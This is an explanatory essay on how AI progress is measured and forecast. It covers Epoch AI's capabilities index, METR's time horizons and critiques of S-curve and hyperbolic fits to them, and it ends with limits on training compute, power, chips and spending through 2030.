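C is now the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the scores together. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. The index has no maximum, and Epoch AI intends equal gaps to represent equal progress, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The best score has risen in a straight line since the first reasoning models in September 2024, at about 14 points a year by Epoch AI's estimate. It reached 167 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's page on that model.

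The other measure is METR's time horizon. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with other METR researchers, timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and defined an AI's 50% time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time. They found that the horizon had grown exponentially since 2019, doubling about every seven months.

The two trends are compatible. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it noted that a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. If that held throughout, 14 points a year would be 2.8 doublings, or one about every four months. The table applies this rule to models at five levels. It also gives each model's score on an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 145, on which each 5-point gain in capability multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by 2.7.

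| ECI | Time horizon, as a multiple of the first row | Score on the imaginary benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 1 | 5% |
| 140 | 4 | 27% |
| 150 | 16 | 73% |
| 160 | 64 | 95% |
| 170 | 256 | 99% |

If a developer releases these models at equal intervals, progress is a straight line in the first column, exponential in the second and an S-curve in the third. The benchmark score levels off while the models keep improving at a constant rate, so steady progress should produce a plateau near 100% on a single test.

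None of these columns is clearly the true one. Time horizons have a real zero, and it makes sense to say that one task is twice as long as another. Employers also pay for labour by the hour, which gives some reason to treat a doubled horizon as a doubled capability. But METR's estimates were 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to time horizon, that one update would have added more capability than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

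The time a task takes people is also an awkward measure of capability. A mathematician may answer in an hour a question that would take a beginner a year of study, yet few people would call the mathematician thousands of times as capable. If the time people need multiplies with each equal step in difficulty, the exponential in METR's chart may partly reflect how long hard tasks take people. Taking the logarithm of the horizon removes the exponential, and Epoch AI does this when it compares METR's trend with others, to put progress on a roughly linear scale.

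The ECI's scale is also a choice, because the S-curve in its formula determines which gains count as equal. With the curve used in the table, a rise from 73% to 88% counts as the same gain as a rise from 88% to 95%. No experiment has shown that these gains are equal, and a differently shaped S-curve would space the same models differently. IQ tests, to which Epoch AI compares its index, have the same weakness. Their designers fix the size of a point by convention, so nobody can show that the gap between 85 and 100 is the same amount of intelligence as the gap between 130 and 145. Epoch AI warns that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points.

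The choice of capability scale affects claims that AI progress has sped up. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's horizon began growing 40% faster that October. It treats the second result as consistent with the first. However, test designers introduced many harder benchmarks in mathematics, coding and reasoning at about the time that developers began training models to reason. If the new benchmarks separate slightly better models more sharply than the old ones did, steady improvement will show up as a faster rise. METR's tasks could have a similar flaw, since they range from short single actions to longer projects in which one mistake can spoil the whole result. The agreement between the two measures would then be weaker evidence of a real acceleration, because it would come partly from a shared distortion. This explanation of the speed-up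 is possible but has not been demonstrated.

### How METR's scale turns minutes into difficulty

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested one of the assumptions behind METR's scale directly. In the version of METR's method that they took as their starting point, an AI's probability p of completing a task that takes a person t minutes follows this formula:

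log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t

Here α is the AI's ability and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of t that makes the right-hand side zero, so it equals 2^(α/β). If α rises linearly, the horizon grows exponentially. The formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI.

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, replaced log₂ t with a spline, a flexible curve made of polynomial pieces that join smoothly. They used the same curve for every AI and required only that it never fall as tasks got longer. They fitted it to METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. METR had typically recorded about four human attempts at each task and averaged the times of the successful ones, but for 29% of tasks it had to rely on an expert's estimate of the time.

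They found that difficulty rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. A task that takes a person half an hour is not much harder for an AI than one that takes three minutes. An AI therefore needs much less improvement to extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's log plot.

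To check that the flexible curve wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian grouped related tasks into 79 families, fitted their models to four-fifths of the families and predicted the results for the rest. They repeated this until every family had been held out once. Their two models predicted better than the baseline on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual AIs, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, so the flat stretch is better supported than any single corrected horizon.

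Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities themselves, the α values, after stretching and shifting them to match METR's scale. The result was almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to those than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons were. METR's chart may therefore work better as a record of general ability on its tasks than as a literal measure of task length. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the estimated horizons have grown exponentially. The fitting doesn't use the models' release dates, so the method doesn't build in the trend over time.

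The longest tasks in METR's set take people about 30 hours, and nobody has measured how difficulty rises beyond that. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the nearly straight relationship between length and difficulty to continue. If difficulty climbs steeply with length above 30 hours, horizons will grow more slowly even if AIs improve as fast as before. If difficulty levels off again, horizons will grow quickly without any acceleration in ability. The link between human time and AI success may also be weak in other kinds of work, as METR found for video-understanding tasks.

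### What remains true on every scale

Changing the scale can turn an exponential into a straight line, or a steady rise into a slowdown. It can also remove an inflection point, since a logistic curve has one on a linear plot but none on a log plot. A claim that AI progress has passed its inflection point therefore needs to specify the scale, and this applies to the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's time horizons.

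Some facts don't depend on the scale. Converting minutes of time horizon into ECI points doesn't change which of two models is ahead, or the date when AI reached a given level. If the conversion is exact, it doesn't change forecasts either, so extending a straight line in ECI gives the same prediction as extending the matching exponential in time horizon. Suppose the best ECI score keeps rising 14 points a year from 167. It reaches 180 in about eleven months. If every 5 points correspond to a doubling of time horizon, those 13 points are a sixfold increase, which also takes about eleven months at 2.8 doublings a year.

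If new models were no better than old ones at anything, progress would look flat on every scale. But a plateau on a benchmark where models already score near the maximum isn't evidence of a halt, and neither is a modest slowdown on one measure. A critic who claims that capability has levelled off needs to show it on tests where scores can still rise, preferably several that measure different things.

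Forecasts of superintelligence depend more on what capability level counts as enough than on whether the curve is exponential. Suppose one forecaster thinks AI can automate its own research once its time horizon reaches a month of work, and another thinks it must reach a year. At 2.8 doublings a year, their forecasts would differ by about 15 months. If difficulty rises more steeply for tasks that long, the gap would be wider, but METR's present tasks can't show by how much.

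## The dispute over fitting an S-curve to METR's time horizons

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues tested whether AI progress had begun to level off by fitting an S-curve and an exponential to METR's time horizons. The S-curve fitted far better and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. By May 2026, METR had published two time horizons far above that curve's ceiling. Much of the S-curve's apparent success came from how the comparison counted errors. A 2025 forum post that counted errors in a similar way had reached the opposite forecast, that the time horizon would soon become infinite.

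### From test results to a trend line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, tested AI models on 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a person at most 30 seconds, such as picking out a script from a list of file names. Another 97 are software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours, and 7 are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure.

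For each model, METR fits a curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and takes the 50% horizon from that curve. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If the gap is fivefold, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour would complete 80% of 12-minute tasks, 64% of half-hour tasks, 36% of two-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. Success therefore declines gradually on either side of the 50% horizon, and models regularly complete some tasks well beyond it.

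Kwa and colleagues got the trend from a second fit, a straight line through the logarithm of the horizon against release date for 12 frontier models from 2019 to 2025. The models' horizons ranged from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Along the line, the horizon doubles every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). The line accounts for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithms.

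The slope of this line is more trustworthy than any single horizon. METR's hired testers took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the people who maintained it, so a horizon depends heavily on whose time METR measures. But if every horizon is wrong by the same factor, the line on a log plot moves up or down and keeps the same slope, and forecasts depend mostly on the slope. Kwa and colleagues calculated that AI would need about eight doublings to get from o1's 39-minute horizon to one working month (167 hours), which would take 4.8 years at their doubling time. Halving every horizon would add 0.6 years to that, while making the doubling time twice as long would add 4.8 years.

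A later post on the forum LessWrong, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports this. ErnestScribbler recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, since an error as large as the usual spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, those tasks would look too short, and the true doubling time could differ from the estimate.

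The slope has also changed. In January 2026 METR moved to a new set of 228 tasks, *Time Horizon 1.1*, and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. A correction in March lowered the newest readings by up to a fifth. Later estimates put the recent doubling time at around four months, compared with nearly seven for the whole period in the original paper.

In an appendix, Kwa and colleagues found that a straight line and a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, both fitted poorly. They chose not to fit curves with more parameters because they had only 12 models and the exponential already fitted well, so they expected extra parameters to fit noise. They noted that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, and that it was "essentially impossible" to predict a plateau without signs of levelling off. Ge and colleagues attribute a stronger claim to METR, that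 an S-curve fitted to the data bends only in the distant future, but the current version of METR's paper does not say this.

METR did not assume its trend would last, either. Kwa and colleagues thought training models to carry out long sequences of actions might have given a one-time boost after 2024, and that limits on computing power would slow growth somewhat. They also expected AI to speed growth up by accelerating AI research. Their forecast's error bars are narrow because they leave out these possibilities, which Kwa and colleagues said accounted for most of their uncertainty.

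### The S-curve that bent in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons, in minutes, for 15 models that had been the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They chose the ceiling, growth rate and inflection date that minimized the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared gaps between the curve and METR's measurements.

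Their S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The square roots of those figures give typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. The S-curve's inflection point came before the last three models in the data, so on this fit growth was already slowing.

The two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR fitted its line to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues scored it on errors in minutes. An exponential fitted to minutes would have scored better than 340. The S-curve also has one more parameter and approaches an exponential as its ceiling rises, so on the same data and measure of error, the best S-curve can never do worse than the best exponential, even if the real trend never levels off.

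Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that the comparison is unfair because each curve minimised a different error, and that they had too few models to set some aside for testing. Their stated aim was to show that a plateau is plausible, which requires only a reasonable fit. But the June 2025 date depends on their choice to measure error in minutes.

### Errors in minutes and errors in doublings

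Suppose a curve is 20% too high for each of five models. The table uses the horizons that Kwa and colleagues report.

| Model | Horizon in minutes | Squared error in minutes | Share of the total | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.03 | 0.00004 | 0% | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.56 | 2.9 | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 28.98 | 33.6 | 6% | 0.26 |
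| o1 | 39.21 | 61.5 | 11% | 0.26 |
| o3 | 110 | 484 | 83% | 0.26 |

The curve misses every model's horizon by the same proportion, yet o3 accounts for five-sixths of the squared error when horizons are measured in minutes. On a log scale, each model contributes equally to the error. The difference between the two scales is even larger for the oldest models. A curve that gave GPT-2 a horizon of 20 seconds instead of 2 would be wrong by a factor of ten, but in minutes this would add no more to the error than missing o3's horizon by 18 seconds.

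A fit in raw minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the newest few models. The 15 squared errors behind METR's score of 340 add up to about 5,100. A curve would get the same score if it matched 14 models exactly and predicted 231 minutes for the fifteenth, whose measured horizon was 160 minutes, roughly the highest in the data. On a log plot, that miss is about half a doubling, or three and a half months of progress on METR's original trend.

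Ignoring the early models produces an S-curve that greatly underestimates their horizons. Ge and colleagues don't print the curve's ceiling, but a logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, which here is June 2025. METR's readings for the models on either side of that date, o3 in April and xAI's Grok 4 in July, were between about 90 and 110 minutes, so the ceiling is close to 200 minutes. An S-curve with that ceiling and inflection point, drawn through o1's 39 minutes, gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 22 seconds in March 2023, while METR's estimate is about 4 minutes. For GPT-2 the curve gives a five-thousandth of a second, while METR measured 2 seconds. These misses of 11-fold and nearly 10,000-fold barely affect the score in minutes, since even the miss on GPT-4 is under four minutes.

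Neither measure of error is simply correct. Someone who wants to know how many minutes of work an AI will be able to do next year has reason to measure errors in minutes. A log fit also gives GPT-2's performance on trivial multiple-choice questions as much weight as o3's performance on day-long projects, even though a method that developers introduced in 2024 may have made the old trend irrelevant.

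But the uncertainty in METR's time horizon estimates grows with the estimates. The factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found would raise a 2-second horizon by less than 3 seconds and a 160-minute horizon by about three and a half hours. A fit that measures errors in minutes gives the most weight to the estimates with the largest errors, while taking logarithms makes the errors roughly equal. That is a good statistical reason to fit the logarithms, and it doesn't assume exponential growth, since one can fit an S-curve to logarithms too.

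### The same mistake in favour of a singularity

The LessWrong post *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates* came out in 2025, after METR had measured GPT-5. Its writer suspected that progress was faster than exponential, by analogy with physical quantities that grow without limit as a material approaches a sudden change of state. The curve was

h = A / (t₁ − t)^q

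Here t is the date, A sets the scale, and t₁ is the date at which the horizon becomes infinite. A larger q makes the curve climb more steeply as that date approaches. The date is a singularity only in the mathematical sense. The writer took it to mean that AI could do any cognitive task a professional software engineer can do, though it might still be unable to make research breakthroughs.

One reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth eventually is that, as Kwa and colleagues point out, an AI able to do everything human experts can do, however long it takes them, has an infinite time horizon. If AI ever reaches that point, its time horizon must grow faster than any exponential on the way there.

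With q equal to 1, the hyperbola's mean squared error was already a third of the exponential's, and it fell further as q rose. The date of the singularity moved with it:

| q | Date of the singularity | Time since AI reached one-month tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 | about a day |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 | about a month |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 | about four months |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 | about seven months |
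| 5 | 11 December 2027 | about a year |

The writer preferred values up to 3, assuming an AI that could do month-long tasks would soon be able to do tasks of any length. All three of those dates have passed, and in METR's November 2026 tests, models still did worse than people on some tasks.

A commenter called gjm found the error in the post's code, which fitted the hyperbola to the horizons and the exponential to their logarithms, then judged both by their errors on the horizons. When gjm fitted the exponential to the horizons too, its total error was 0.107, against 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2. The writer checked the result, agreed, and put a correction at the top of the post.

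Ge and colleagues' comparison of 27 with 340 has the same flaw, although they disclosed the mismatch. Fitting the exponential on a log scale but scoring it in minutes made a hyperbola, which rises to infinity, look better in one case and an S-curve, which flattens, look better in the other. When the hyperbola and the exponential were fitted the same way, the exponential did better. The same correction could not have made the exponential beat the S-curve, because an S-curve can match an exponential closely, so only new data can fairly test one against the other.

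### Readings after the fit

Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 4.6 in the same month as the preprint by Ge and colleagues. The model's 12-hour horizon is 3.6 times the S-curve's ceiling. In May, METR listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, nearly five times the ceiling, on its page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Astral Codex Ten put the S-curve first in a list of wrong predictions that a trend would bend, with a chart on which the next model to appear lies off the curve.

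These estimates come from METR's newer tasks, but the S-curve was fitted to estimates from the older ones. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose from 137 minutes on the old tasks to 214 on the new ones, a factor of about 1.6. If the change of tasks raised Opus 4.6's estimate by the same factor, its horizon on the old tasks would be about 460 minutes, still more than twice the ceiling. Its old-task horizon would be under 200 minutes only if the new tasks had raised its estimate more than threefold. Single estimates of this length are uncertain, but the one for Mythos Preview supports the same conclusion.

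The exponential also missed, but by less than the S-curve. Starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, METR's original doubling time of 207 days gives about 5 hours for February 2026. The reconstructed S-curve gives just under 3 hours. The adjusted reading for Opus 4.6 is between 7 and 8 hours. The trend since 2024, with a four-month doubling time, came closest, though its projection of just under 10 hours was a little too high on the adjusted scale.

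The S-curve's failure fits the bias that Sandberg and colleagues found in logistic curves fitted to early data. Ge and colleagues' curve had its inflection point five months before their last measurement and a ceiling about a quarter above that measurement. Later measurements refute this ceiling but not the wider claim that growth in time horizons will slow, which can be true with a ceiling of any height.

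### Base models multiplied by reasoning

The single S-curve was only the first half of Ge and colleagues' argument. They also proposed that recent progress came from two separate technologies. The base model is what a developer gets from scaling up data and model size, and reasoning is what it adds by training the model to work through problems at length, as OpenAI first did with o1. They multiply the two:

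h = γ₁ · b(d) · [1 + γ₂ · r(d)]

The functions b and r are S-curves in the release date d, one for base models and one for reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of their contributions. For a model without reasoning, r is zero and only the base matters. Multiplying the contributions assumes that better reasoning adds more to a stronger base model, which Ge and colleagues find realistic because reasoning can't exist without a strong base.

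They fitted this model to the successes and failures on individual tasks instead of to the 15 horizons. The fit put the inflection point for base models at 21 November 2024 and for reasoning at 6 June 2026. On this account, the growth of base models slowed because scaling became too expensive, and reasoning kept the overall trend going. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's original exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. They read METR's exponential as a prediction that new breakthroughs will keep arriving in time to sustain the trend.

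Ge and colleagues also tried exponentials and flexible splines in place of the two S-curves. The mean squared errors in minutes were 204 for the S-curves, 512 for the splines and 2,875 for the exponentials. This comparison is fairer than the one between 27 and 340, because all three versions have the same structure and were fitted the same way. The errors are still measured in minutes, though, so an exponential that overshoots the newest models is penalized very heavily. The S-curve version has six adjustable numbers, and Ge and colleagues say that its advantage over METR's line, which has two, isn't rigorous evidence.

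The date for reasoning is the weaker of the two because it depends largely on the choice of formula. It falls more than six months after the last model in the data, and developers had been training models to reason for little more than a year.

### What the theorem proves

To support the two-part model, Ge and colleagues proved a theorem about a product of k S-curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced:

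f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Here x is time, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the standard S-curve from 0 to 1, and α is the gap between inflection points, which must be at least 2. The theorem puts limits on f in three periods:

- Up to x = 0, f is proportional to e^(kx), to within a factor of five.
- Between x = 0 and the last inflection point at x = kα, f is roughly exp[−(α/2)(k − x/α)²].
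- After the last inflection point, f lies between a quarter of its maximum and the maximum.

Long before its inflection point, each S-curve grows like eˣ, so the product of k of them grows like e^(kx). Each time one levels off, one fewer curve contributes to the growth. After the last one passes its inflection point, the product can rise at most fourfold.

Ge and colleagues conclude that progress "continues exponentially" until the final inflection point, but in their own formula the growth rate falls each time one of the S-curves levels off. The next table shows this for four S-curves with inflection points at times 3, 6, 9 and 12.

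| Time | S-curves past their inflection point | Growth rate of the product | Doubling time, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.95 | 1 |
| 4.5 | 1 | 2.99 | 1.3 |
| 7.5 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| 10.5 | 3 | 1.01 | 3.9 |
| 13.5 | 4 | 0.19 | 20 |

On an ordinary graph, the product of the four S-curves rises steeply until the end, but on a log plot it bends well before the last inflection point. By the time three of the curves have bent, the doubling time is almost four times what it was at the start. If METR's trend had come from a fixed set of technologies levelling off one after another, its doubling time should have lengthened, but it has shortened since 2024.

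The two-part model avoids this problem because it drops the theorem's assumption that all the S-curves grow from the beginning. In the two-part model, reasoning contributes nothing until o1 arrives and then adds a new source of growth, so the overall rate can rise. This is more realistic, but it weakens the link between the theorem and the forecast. What happens next depends on whether another technology with as large an effect arrives, and Ge and colleagues say this can be judged only from knowledge of the field.

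They also acknowledge that nobody has tested the multiplicative assumption, and that their two components crudely divide a process that also includes data, network design and several kinds of training. Developers don't publish enough about their leading models to support a finer division. The version for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, keeps the main claims but has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract still puts the inflection point in the past, and adds a call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

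### The limit of METR's measurements

The two-part model's distinctive prediction is for the period after July 2026, just when METR's scale stopped giving precise readings. To measure a horizon of a given length, METR needs many tasks of about that length, including some that the model fails. Few of its tasks are long enough for the newest models. Long tasks are expensive to create because people must spend days attempting them, and the results often need marking by hand. On many of the longer tasks, fewer than half of the human attempts succeeded. METR says that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so its figure for Mythos Preview is only a lower bound.

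METR's series ends in a lower bound, so it can't show whether growth has slowed. METR's tasks would have produced much the same result whether horizons had levelled off at 20 hours or continued to 100. According to Nguyen and Fithian, Mythos was the last model METR added to the original plot.

In November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report from MIT Technology Review. That counts against a general plateau in mid-2026. Models did worse on tasks where success depends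 on judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A weakness at judgment need not mean slower progress. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear feedback or a changing environment. Each additional kind lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, but success rose about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones. However, none of those tasks scored above 8 out of 16, and Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so their result may not carry over to work like that.

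Data from inside the companies is also mixed. In a separate report that month, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The scores use Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so they aren't time horizons, but such a speed-up would be unexpected if AI progress had passed an inflection point in June 2025. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data on its own research work, in which the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implied.

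## Limits on computing power and spending

METR's tasks can't show whether capability is levelling off, but a critic can also look for slowing growth in AI's inputs. Premise 3 of the objection is that those inputs are near their limits. Training compute is the easiest to check, because outsiders can estimate the amounts of chips, electricity and money involved.

### Three factors behind the growth of compute

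The compute in a training run is the product of three quantities:

training compute = value of the chips × operations per second per dollar of chips × length of the run

The training compute of notable AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, by Epoch AI's estimate. In a study of run lengths, Epoch AI estimated that operations per dollar grow 1.35 times a year and run lengths 1.4 times. At those rates, the value of the chips must grow about 2.1 times a year for training compute to grow fourfold. OpenAI's spending on compute grew at a similar pace, about 2.2 times, in the year to mid-2025, according to Epoch AI.

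| What keeps growing | Growth in training compute per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| All three factors | 4.0× | 1.7 years |
| Chip value and operations per dollar | 2.9× | 2.2 years |
| Operations per dollar, with chip value rising 2% a year | 1.4× | 7.2 years |

Money accounts for more than half of the slope of compute growth on a log plot. If the value of the chips stopped growing while the other two factors kept growing, compute would take about 3.6 years to grow tenfold, more than twice as long as now.

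### Operations per dollar

Chips have lately improved faster than the 1.35 in that calculation. Epoch AI found that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025 (90% interval 36% to 66%). Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. An S-curve fitted to the figures in mid-2024 would have shown progress levelling off just before the fastest growth in the series.

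Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but is about 200 times as powerful, so each dollar buys about 37 times as much computing power. Over nine years, that is also a gain of about 49% a year.

Some of the recent gain may be hard to repeat. Google's TPU v6e chip offered 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300 in late 2025, partly because Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturers for the TPU, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's profit. Switching entirely to in-house chips would raise average performance per dollar only once. The figures also come from specification sheets, and a fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly. The Federal Reserve (2026) describes high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged beside the processor, as "becoming a binding constraint as models scale". Two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix,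 make most of it.

### The longest training run worth doing

Run length has a ceiling that follows from a short calculation. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting earlier gives the run more time but commits it to older chips and older methods. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length T that ends on that date has an effective compute proportional to

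T · e^(−gT)

This is largest when T = 1/g. With algorithms improving threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, the combined factor is 4.05, so g is ln 4.05, or about 1.4. The best run therefore lasts 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI reports the same figure, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

Epoch AI gathered training times for 38 leading language models since 2020. If the trend continues, training runs will reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027, though the date could fall anywhere from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, training compute would grow 2.9-fold a year instead of fourfold, unless developers made up the difference with more chips, either by building clusters faster or by spreading a run over several sites.

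Of the three factors, run length is closest to its limit, but that limit depends on how fast algorithms improve. If they improved only 1.5-fold a year, developers would gain less by waiting for better ones, and the best run length would be about 17 months. If algorithms improved more slowly, longer runs would therefore be worthwhile and would offset a little of the lost progress.

### Epoch AI's 2024 estimates for 2030

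In August 2024, the largest known training runs used about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. If that number kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach 2 × 10²⁹ in six years, exceeding GPT-4's training compute by the same factor as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates the largest run that each of four constraints would allow. It counts chips in units of the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time.

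| Constraint | Largest run by 2030, in operations | What the range assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Power, single campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) |
| Power, many sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2 to 45 GW |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | The equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | Text, images and video, but no AI-generated data |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | Current network designs |

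The power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on 16,000 H100s drawing about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, a simpler number format to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed 24-fold, so the run would draw about 200 times Llama's power, or about 6 gigawatts.

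Epoch AI assumed that the power supply of American data centres would grow from about 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030 and that other uses would take 60 GW. If one company had a third of the remaining 30 GW and put 80% of its share into a single run, it would have about 8 GW, only slightly more than the 6 GW needed. The calculation already assumes a run of about seven months, three times Llama's 72 days, so there is little more to gain from longer runs.

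Paying for power stations looked like less of a problem, since Epoch AI expected powering the chips to cost about 40% as much as the chips themselves by 2030. But getting electricity to the site is slow, because new transmission lines take about ten years and new power plants had recently waited an average of five years to connect to the grid.

Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need almost 20 million H100-equivalent chips. If no developer could obtain more than a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to be about 100 million, which Epoch AI expected to be available. AI processors used only a small part of the world's capacity for making advanced chips, so it thought the bottlenecks would be high-bandwidth memory and the packaging step that joins memory to processor.

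Latency, the delay as signals pass between chips, limits how fast a model can train. A model trains on data in batches and has to finish one before it can learn from the next. Larger models have more layers for each batch to pass through, and beyond some point bigger batches stop helping. This limit is well above the other three. Data has the widest range of the four, and how much usable data remains is a question that belongs with the limits on algorithms.

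Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. It considered electrical power the most likely obstacle, followed by the supply of chips. It left open whether anyone would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars that the necessary computing cluster would cost.

### How the estimates look in 2026

Chip supply has grown faster than Epoch AI's scenario required. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025 and that the world's stock tripled during that year, so about 13 million of them were new. If yearly additions grow 2.5-fold, the latest measured rate, the total will pass 50 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million during 2027, three years before the scenario requires that many. The count includes chips that nobody has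 switched on yet, and some of the older ones will have been retired by then.

Power capacity has also grown faster than a cautious reader would have expected in 2024. OpenAI had 0.2 GW of data-centre capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and it forecasts a figure in the low double digits for 2027. That would exceed the 8 GW that Epoch AI thought one company might have for a single training run in 2030, though OpenAI needs much of its capacity to serve customers. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, the record would rise from about 1 GW in 2026 to 5 GW about two years later.

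Epoch AI correctly predicted which parts of a chip would run short. According to a March 2026 entry in its *Data Insights*, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, not the processors, were the bottlenecks on chip production in 2025.

The least plausible assumption in the 2024 scenario may now be that a leading company would devote about 80% of its chips to training. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reported that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, and You found that the price of renting a chip had risen by about 30% that year. Chips used to serve customers are unavailable for training, so the scenario's training run might not happen even if the world had all the hardware it assumes. Developers have disclosed little about their largest models since early 2025, so public evidence on actual training runs is limited.

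### Why each step up takes longer

In September 2025, Epoch AI argued that compute growth would slow for a reason the 2024 analysis had set aside. Investors don't know what a much larger model will earn, so they prefer to scale up about tenfold at a time and check the returns before deciding on the next step. Each step takes longer than the one before because larger investments require slower kinds of construction.

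| What the developer has to do | Spending on compute | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

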